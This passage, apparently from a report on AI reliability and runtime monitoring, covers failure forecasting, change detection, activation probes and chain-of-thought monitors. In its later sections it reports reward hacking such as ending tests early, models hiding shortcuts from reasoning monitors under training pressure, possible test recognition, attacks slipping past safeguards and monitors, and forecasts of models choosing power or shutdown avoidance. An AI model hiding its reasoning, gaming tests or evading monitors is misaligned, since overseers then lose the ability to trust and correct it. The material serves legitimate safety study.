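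Another language model checked the records of each run for broken rules, such as opening an account without checking the customer's identity. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues keep these safety scores out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still have a high average score. They list possible mistakes by the model that checked the records among the study's limitations.

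### Confidence after the fact

After an agent finished a task, the team asked it to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. By then it had seen any error messages and, on τ-bench, the customer's replies, so these scores don't test whether anyone can forecast a result before the run. They could help an operator decide which finished answers a person should check, but they come too late to stop an action the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund.

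Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

The results for Google's models show that these confidence scores can be of little use. The Brier scores below are in the usual form, where lower is better. The last column gives the score from ignoring the agent's confidence and predicting its average success rate for every task.

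| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score from the average alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
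| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Forecasting the average success rate for every task does better in all eight rows. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence on GAIA still ranks successes above failures fairly well, so an operator could correct the numbers using past results. Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence is much less informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model, its Brier score was 0.20 on the benchmark where it succeeded 62.8% of the time, and the average alone would have given 0.23. On the other benchmark the two were equal, at 0.16.

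### Whether reliability has lagged behind capability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. On the dashboard, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models on the dashboard are those in the paper, and Princeton says it had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

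The score is flat partly because robustness makes up a third of it, and the weakest agent's robustness was already 0.92, which left almost no room to rise. Predictability rose from 0.43 for the weakest agent to 0.84 for the most reliable, but much of this follows from the higher success rate. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. The conclusion holds best for discrimination, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across the agents and did not improve steadily with accuracy.

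Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails would make these experiments redundant, since it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim to be certain. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep moving to harder tasks. As long as agents fail, two with the same success rate can differ in whether they fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks.

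The reply also holds for agents much better than these. A shop that handles 10,000 refunds a day with a 99.9% success rate still gets about ten wrong each day, and it can prevent these errors far more easily if they all involve, for example, orders in two currencies. Another objection is that variation can be useful, such as when people want an agent to suggest new ideas. Rabanser and colleagues agree and recommend leaving out the consistency scores in such cases.

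The study used only two benchmarks and one scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) for each. A different scaffold might have changed the results considerably.

### Repeated errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether powerful future systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. To study this in current models, they split errors into two parts:

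error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a consistent tendency towards a wrong result, and variance is the scatter between attempts. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. For a single pass-or-fail test that a model passes with probability p, the squared-error version works out as

(1 − p) = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

At p = 0.8, the error of 0.20 consists of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so the error-incoherence is 80%. A model that always fails the test has an error-incoherence of zero.

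Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about how the model would act in risky situations. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Errors were more scattered on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

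Harder questions also tend to produce longer reasoning, so the team then compared answers to the same question, splitting them into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, though its accuracy was about the same. This is the study's best evidence, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes error-incoherence, because a model may reason for longer after its reasoning has already gone wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence somewhat, as did combining several answers into one.

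Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Compared with smaller models, their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They conclude that size alone is unlikely to eliminate inconsistent errors, and that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

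That forecast goes well beyond the measurements. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model gets better. For example, if a model goes from never passing a test to passing it 30% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from zero to 30%. The multiple-choice results use a different formula, but the share still rises whenever bias falls faster than variance. The method also measures distance from the correct answer, not what the model is aiming at, so an agent that deliberately pursued an unwanted goal in one run out of twenty would show up mainly as variance. Finally, the comparison by size used models with at most 32 billion parameters.

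The split is still useful to an operator because consistent and scattered errors need different treatment. If an agent always gets a certain kind of claim wrong, running it again won't help, but people can learn to predict the failure. If its errors are scattered, the operator can compare several attempts, as long as none of them has already transferred money.

Scattered errors also limit how accurate any forecast can be. For a task with an 80% chance of success, the best possible forecast is 80%, and its expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which equals the variance in the example above.

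### Training a second model to forecast the first

To get as close as possible to this limit, a forecaster would have to know each task's chance of success. An assessor is a second model that learns to estimate that chance. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues call the system that does the work the base system and the one that forecasts its success the "alt" system. The assessor receives a description of the case, and sometimes of the base system or its user, and learns to predict the validity indicator, such as 1 for a correct refund and 0 for a wrong one. To train it, developers run the base system on many cases, mark the results, and adjust the assessor until its probabilities give a low Brier score or do well on a similar measure. Its forecast can be ready before the base system starts, unlike the confidence scores in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments.

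Suppose the online shop's refund agent is right on 90% of claims. Someone who states 90% every time gets a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Now suppose an assessor learns to recognize complicated claims, which make up a fifth of the total. The agent is right on 54% of those and on 99% of the simple ones, which still averages 90%. The assessor's Brier score is then

0.8 × (0.99 × 0.01) + 0.2 × (0.54 × 0.46) ≈ 0.058.

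If the shop sends every complicated claim to an employee, it prevents 92% of the agent's errors while the agent still handles 80% of the work.

An assessor needs inputs that stay informative when the cases change. If it reads only the text of a claim, it might learn that claims mentioning a particular brand of shoe tend to go wrong, which won't help once the shop stops selling that brand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by describing what each task demands of whoever does it. They call their collection of rated questions ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

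A language model rates each question on 18 scales, following written rules that people can also apply. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which matters because a model may have memorized a common question, and volume, which matters because a question with ten easy sums gives ten chances to make a mistake. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and its top category is "5 or above". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, because a multiple-choice question is easier to get right by luck.

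The battery has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Each question is rated on 18 scales, which makes 289,944 ratings. The team ran 15 language models on the questions and compared the results with the demands, which also gave each model a profile of abilities. If a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one would expect the model to fail because its level on the second ability is too low, which an average score would not show.

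To make forecasts, the team trained an assessor to predict the model's result from the demand levels. They compared it with assessors that used the question's text, either through embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or by fine-tuning a language model. The assessor based on demands gave better forecasts, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were missing from its training data. Forecasts are most valuable for such tasks, since people already have results for familiar ones.

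Some of this success may not carry over to agents. Zhou and colleagues expect atypicality, volume and guessability to account for an important part of the predictability, but a refund claim has no answer options to guess from. A benchmark question also usually contains everything that makes it hard, whereas a refund agent may discover only in step 6 that the order record contradicts the customer. A rating of the customer's message could not account for that. A new model also has to answer rated questions before anyone can train an assessor for it.

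*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies the same idea to risk. It uses demand levels as inputs to assessors that predict risk before the model answers.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

An assessor learns from failures, so it can't learn much about a kind of failure that never occurred in testing. A developer might try 1,000 requests without a single dangerous answer and then release the model to people who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information out of the 1,000 harmless answers. A request that produced a safe answer once may produce a dangerous one in, say, one attempt out of 10,000. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. Their method has five steps:

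1. Collect a sample of requests from the same source as the later ones. They used 100 to 1,000.
2. Estimate p for each request. One can draw many answers and count, or use the model's own token probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful text.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
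5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score found there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight, so every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p for the worst request by the same factor. In the following hypothetical example, the factor is 0.75.

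| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Its elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | forecast |

The developer may care less about the single worst request than about the chance that any request succeeds. If each one has its own probability pᵢ, that chance is

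1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 requests that each have a chance of only 1 in 100,000, it is already 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with the results in sets of up to 90,000 requests, or up to 500,000 for the chance of any success. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores in the sample instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

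| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten. Together, these figures imply that the other 28% were wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. However, the probabilities were tiny because most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, and the average error was less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimating less often may be the more important advantage, since an underestimate could lead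 a developer to release a dangerous model.

The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller, more realistic test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. For the worst request, the forecast was off by an average factor of about 1.5 (0.17 in powers of ten). In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst request's probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues also varied the standing instructions that tell a model what job it has, and forecast how often it would choose to gain power or avoid a shutdown. The average error was five percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when no instruction in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need the forecast. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently in a real task.

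The shop can use an assessor to identify which claim to keep away from its agent. With the line through the top ten, a developer can estimate how bad the worst request is likely to be, but can't identify that request. The estimate also becomes less certain the further the line is extended. The experiments covered increases of up to a thousand times. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of requests, but nobody could check that before a release.

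### New conditions and recognizable tests

Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same source as the sample. They suggest drawing the sample from earlier users' requests or from a small trial, which would make the assumption more realistic. Later requests may still differ, because people seeking dangerous instructions try another approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a better model.

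The system may also change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that test evidence is valid only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same. If an operator changes a prompt, a tool, a rule or the model, someone has to retest whatever the change could affect. For the refund agent, even a new returns policy would make some of the old results irrelevant, including those used to train its assessor.

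A harder problem arises if a model can tell that it is being tested. When Princeton's researchers audited their GAIA set-up, they found that the path to attached files contained the benchmark's name, that some agents had gone straight to websites that host the answers, and that the correct answers were in a folder the agents could open. Princeton removed the name and the answers, and blocked the common websites that hosted them.

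Looking up answers inflates the success rate, but a model that recognizes a test could also behave more carefully than it otherwise would. Repeating the task doesn't reveal this, because all five runs take place in the same recognizable setting and would give similar results. An assessor trained on those runs would learn to forecast the careful behaviour, and the extrapolation from rare failures would start from probabilities that are too low. Removing the benchmark's name takes away one clue, but the airline customers' neatly defined problems may be another. Requests from real customers would look more natural, but the agent would still need an imitation payment system to practise on, and it might notice the imitation.

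## Detecting a failure while the system runs

Tests can't cover every condition a system meets in use, so its operator also has to monitor it while it runs. The refund monitor compared each payment with the order records. A monitor could also check other things, some of which give an earlier warning.

### What a monitor can watch

| What the monitor watches | Earliest warning | Example from the refund shop |
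|---|---|---|
| Inputs unlike the training data | Before the model starts | A claim in a language missing from the training data |
| The model's uncertainty | As the model picks each token | "€40" and "€400" have almost the same probability |
| Activations inside the network | As the model processes each token | Internal numbers resemble those from earlier fraud attempts |
| Written reasoning | Before the action it leads to | "The order is too old, but I can change the date" |
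| Outputs | When the text is finished, before delivery if the operator holds it | A letter promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids |
| Actions | When the agent requests a tool, before the tool runs if the operator holds the request | A request to pay €4,000 on a €40 order |
| Final outcomes | Seconds to months after the action | An audit finds that the goods never came back |

The earliest signals are only loosely related to the outcome. The system may handle an unusual claim easily and get an ordinary-looking one wrong. Uncertainty about the next token can also be harmless, as it was with Feynman's birthplace. The shop cares about the final outcome, but the money may be gone by the time anyone knows it. Late signals are still useful for checking whether the early ones are reliable.

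Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while producing its output. A probe is a small classifier that detects a pattern in them, such as one that tends to accompany requests for help with a cyberattack. Probes add little computation because the model already has to compute the activations. But they require access to those activations, which a company that rents its model over the internet usually doesn't have.

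### How soon a rise in errors shows

One deleted database is enough to show that something is wrong. A rise in the agent's error rate from 1% to 5% is harder to notice, because the agent already made occasional mistakes. The shop has to decide how many wrong refunds, and how close together, should count as a change in the error rate.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for this in 1954, called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it together with later theory. For the refund agent it works as follows:

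1. Take the next refund whose outcome is known. Divide the probability of that outcome at the new error rate by its probability at the old one, and take the natural logarithm. A wrong refund scores ln(0.05/0.01), or +1.609. A correct one scores ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041.
2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total has reached a threshold, h. Otherwise return to step 1.

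In symbols, with f₀ and f₁ for the old and new probabilities, the total after outcome n is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ)]).

One wrong refund raises the total as much as 39 correct ones lower it. At an error rate of 1%, about 99 correct refunds come between errors, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 5%, only about 19 do, so the total climbs. Without step 3, a good month would leave the total far below zero, and new errors would have to make up that deficit before they could trigger an alarm.

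A lower CUSUM threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated measurements whose average shifts by a tenth of their standard deviation at the 500th measurement. The shift is too small to see in a plot, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised an alarm 60 measurements later. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at measurement 112.

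*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that a threshold of h gives, on average, at least eʰ outcomes before a false alarm. If the shop accepts one false alarm per 100,000 refunds, a threshold of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, is therefore high enough. Eight wrong refunds in a row would reach it.

The best achievable delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / D(f₁‖f₀).

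D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two situations look. Here it is the average score per refund after the change:

D = 0.05 × 1.609 + 0.95 × (−0.0412) ≈ 0.0413.

The delay is then 11.5/0.0413, or about 280 labelled outcomes (refunds marked as right or wrong). Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM reaches this limit and that no other rule can do appreciably better when false alarms are very rare. At moderate false-alarm rates, the formula is only a guide.

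| Error rate rises from 1% to | D | Labelled outcomes needed | One label a second | One label an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,940 | 49 minutes | 4 months |
| 5% | 0.0413 | 279 | 4.6 minutes | 11.6 days |
| 50% | 1.61 | 7 | 7 seconds | 7 hours |

One false alarm per 100,000 outcomes means roughly one a day if a label arrives every second, but one in eleven years if a label arrives every hour. At the hourly rate, the shop might accept more false alarms to get a faster warning. But the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes between false alarms, so allowing one every 1,000 outcomes, or about every six weeks, shortens the wait only from 11.6 days to seven.

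Each row of the table assumes that the shop guessed the new error rate correctly when it set the scores. Guessing too low is fairly harmless. If the shop prepares for 5% and the rate jumps to 50%, the alarm takes about 15 outcomes instead of seven. But if the shop guesses too high and the rate rises only to 2%, the scores for 5% are still negative on average, so the alarm may not come for a very long time.

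The shop also loses money while it waits. At an error rate of 5%, about 14 of the 279 refunds are wrong, which costs €560 at €40 each. Those 14 are well below the shop's limit of 100 wrong refunds. But if its staff can label only one refund in ten, 2,790 refunds go out before the alarm, and about 140 of them are wrong, which exceeds the limit. If the labels arrive a week late, the alarm is delayed by another week.

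*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the same theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up within an answer. Itkin tested monitors on 2,700 answers, of which 943 contained invented material. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay under the formula was about 1.3 tokens. The fastest monitor took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the cases. The invented passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical one had already ended when the alarm came.

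Even that result allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens, or about one per answer, since the answers averaged about 120 tokens. Itkin calculates that a monitor would have to be about a hundred times stricter with each token to flag only 1% of the clean answers. He attributes most of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens to the score, which used less than a quarter of the information in the monitor's 33 measurements. Neither adding another informative measurement nor changing the training helped. The 1.3 figure is itself optimistic because it rests on the assumption that neighbouring tokens are independent.

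### When most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of successful actions. Whether an alarm from it is worth believing depends on how common failures are. If r is the share of actions that fail, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

rc / [rc + (1 − r)f].

| Failures | Real alarms per million actions | False alarms per million actions | Share of alarms that are real |
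|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but in the last row an employee would look at about a thousand false alarms for every real one, and might well stop reading them carefully. Reducing this ratio much would require a lower false-alarm rate, since catching 100% of failures instead of 95% would barely change it.

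Reviewing a monitor's false alarms can easily cost more than running the monitor. *Escalate or Close* (2026) studies a fast model that screens requests to a website for attacks and passes suspicious ones to a slower examination. Screening ten million requests a day with Jev, the cheaper of two screening models, would cost about $93,000 a year. If Jev passes on 5% of harmless requests, or about half a million a day, examining them costs more than the screening if each examination costs more than $0.0005. People could not examine that many requests, since at a minute each the work would occupy more than a thousand full-time employees.

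A two-stage arrangement like this is still the usual way to catch rare failures, as long as the second stage is also automatic and passes on very few cases. But the second stage never examines what the first stage misses. *Escalate or Close* put a filter that uses even less compute than Jev in front of it, so that Jev received only a fifth of harmless traffic. The share of recent attacks that reached the slow examination fell from 98% to 73%.

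### Probes against text classifiers

The other way to screen requests is to have a second language model read the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitors used only the request, so they could flag it before Gemini answered.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash as text classifier | Google's selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
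|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Missed attacks in short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed attacks in very long requests | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks in longer conversations | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |

The averaging probe's 99.1% result is a clear case of distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues had trained it only on short requests. It averages its scores over all tokens, so one harmful sentence barely changes the average when it sits among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The selected probe was also trained on short requests, but it uses the highest score from any group of ten neighbouring tokens, and that score does not shrink as the text gets longer.

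Because attacks are rare in real traffic, Kramár and colleagues set the alarm thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A developer more worried about attacks would choose a lower threshold and get different results from those in the table.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the text classifier. When the team sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the requests the probe was unsure about, about 8% of the total, the combined error was lower than with either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

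In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) followed whole agent sessions instead of single requests. They built a probe for Beam, a language model from their own company, Reflection AI. The probe scores each token based on that token and what came before it. To check whether alarms came at the right place, they divided the sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The test set had about 25,000 harmful chunks and 92,000 harmless ones.

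The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. The team had set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate dataset. In the test, the probe flagged 5.4%.

This comparison gives the probe an advantage. A language model labelled the chunks using a long series of questions, and the probe had been trained on about a million labels of the same kind, while Kimi K3 was given a written policy and judged each chunk once. The team also left out chunks with inconclusive labels, which are probably the hardest. On isolated requests from another benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

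Almost half the test sessions contained something harmful, a much higher share than in normal use. The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless programming sessions. At that rate, a million such sessions would produce 5,600 false alarms. If another 100 sessions were harmful and the probe caught them all, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Kimi K3 flagged only 0.03% of the harmless programming sessions, but it judged each session as a whole and so had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

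Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. With the monitor, the share of all attempts that succeeded without raising an alarm by the end of the response fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, at least one successful attack still went unnoticed. People can learn to evade a monitor once it is in use, and replaying recorded attacks doesn't test this.

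Each team chose its own data, thresholds and definition of harm, so it is hard to rank these monitors against those of other developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that several developers publish detection rates for monitors that read a model's reasoning, but that there is no standardized benchmark for those monitors either.

### Monitoring written reasoning

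A monitor that reads a reasoning model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out, may notice a bad plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI, which also monitors its own coding agents, tested this in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, checked programming agents such as o3-mini for reward hacking, or earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task.

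Monitoring worked much better when the monitor could read the model's reasoning. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the agent ended tests early to make them appear to pass. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, it caught 95%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar advantage in models of a different design, whose final answers sometimes omitted explanations that appeared in their reasoning.

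A model's reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News. A better monitor would not fix this, because the evidence is missing from the text. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) concludes that such monitoring can be unreliable, even though its monitor had the full reasoning and was told exactly which influence to look for.

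Training can make the omissions more common. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) uses an existing small training run, which was not part of any released model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

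A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have caught 88.8% of all shortcuts at first and 63.6% later. It would have raised alarms less often, and an operator could easily have mistaken this for an improvement. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The direct pressure was therefore probably the cause, although two small runs are not enough to estimate the size of the effect in a full-sized model. OpenAI's experiments in 2025 gave similar evidence. When researchers penalized the reasoning, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer wrote about its cheating.

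A developer who wants to use a model's written reasoning to warn of failures therefore has a reason not to score it during training. An operator who buys the finished model can't tell from the reasoning alone whether the developer scored it, and needs to compare it with a second signal, such as the model's actions or audited outcomes.

### Holding an action until a check finishes

An alarm about a payment is much more useful before the payment is made than after. If the payment system holds each refund until a check finishes, a wrong refund does no harm while the check runs, however long that takes. A check that runs after the refund is sent can only help with later refunds.

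In a hypothetical example, the shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a day and gets ten wrong. An automatic check takes one second, catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones. It therefore raises about 109 alarms a day. An employee needs two minutes to review a refund and, for simplicity, always gets it right.

| Arrangement | Delay for customers | Staff time per day | Wrong refunds prevented |
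|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check after payment | None | 3.6 hours | None of the ten |
| Automatic check before payment, with flagged refunds held for an employee | One second for most, longer for 109 | 3.6 hours | 9 |
| An employee reviews every refund before payment | Hours, if staff work through a queue | 333 hours | 10 |

At €25 an hour, the second arrangement costs about €90 in wages and prevents €360 in losses. The third costs over €8,300 to prevent €400 in losses. The first prevents none of the losses from these ten errors, because the shop can't recover the money. It would still reveal a repeated fault, and the shop could then stop the agent. When people can undo an action, such as a change to a draft, checking it afterwards may be enough.

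*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) offers the same choice for probes in an open-source program. An inline probe can stop the model before its next token, but the model has to wait for the probe. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and doesn't delay the response, but the text may already have reached the user by the time the probe raises an alarm.

Holding back every token until a probe has scored it can add only a short delay. When Alfano and colleagues did this with 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's processors, the typical time to the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, an increase that a person reading a chat would hardly notice. The system also produced 4.8% less text, but an extra processor for the probe reduced that loss to 0.6%.

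Human approval is much slower. If an agent needs five minutes of someone's attention at each of 100 steps, the task takes more than eight hours longer. An operator can avoid most of this delay by holding only irreversible actions for approval. Of these arrangements, only holding deletions works for the shop's customer database. The shop doesn't need to predict which deletion the agent might attempt, as long as every deletion goes through the check.

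Holding actions also makes false alarms more harmful, because each one now blocks or delays a correct action. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor that had a discrimination of 0.94 but reduced the agent's success rate once it could intervene. A monitor can rank failures above successes very well and still interrupt too many runs that would have succeeded, so an operator has to measure results with the monitor intervening.

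The operator must also decide what happens if the check itself crashes or takes too long. Khatri's program lets an inline probe "fail open", so the model continues without the check, or "fail closed", so the model stops. A shop would probably choose to fail open for a chat about opening hours. If it did the same for refunds, every payment would go through unchecked while the monitor was overloaded, perhaps when the shop was busiest.

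## Automatic responses that act before a deadline

Some systems, such as a car halfway round a bend, can't pause for a check the way a shop can hold a refund. Engineers protect these systems with runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one before safety is lost.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, does the normal work. A simple, verified controller can bring the system to safety but does little else. A decision module monitors the system and chooses which controller's commands to carry out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety proof does not depend on the complex controller, so engineers can replace it without repeating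 the proof.

The decision module can't wait until the system breaks a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. They therefore separate the allowed states, C_A, which break no rule at the moment, from the safe states, C_S. A state x is safe if the trusted controller, taking over there, would keep the system within the rules from then on:

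C_S = { x : φ_b(t; x) is in C_A for all t ≥ 0 }.

For a car, x could be its position and speed. φ_b(t; x) is the state it reaches after the trusted controller has driven for a time t. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule in compact form:

u_act = u_des if φ₁(x, u_des) is in C_S, and u_b otherwise.

The complex controller proposes a command, u_des, and the module predicts φ₁, the state the system would reach one time step later if it followed that command. If φ₁ is in the set of safe states, C_S, the module lets the command through; otherwise it substitutes the trusted controller's command, u_b. The module must check one step ahead because switching after the system has left C_S would be too late.

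This approach requires predicting only what the trusted controller could do if it took over, which is easier than predicting what the neural network will do ten seconds from now.

Engineers can calculate the safe states beforehand, or the module can simulate a recovery at every step. A precalculated set is quick to look up but usually leaves out many safe states. A simulation fits the current situation better, but it has to finish in time, and its errors tend to grow as the recovery gets longer. The simulated recovery also has to end somewhere safe. A car can stop. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle for an aeroplane and a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

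If the safe set is too small, the module switches away from the complex controller too early and so uses it less. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this loss on a path-following wheeled robot whose complex controller had learned by imitating examples. They did the heavy calculations for different conditions at design time, and the module put together the safe set for the current conditions while the robot drove. The module could also choose between several trusted controllers.

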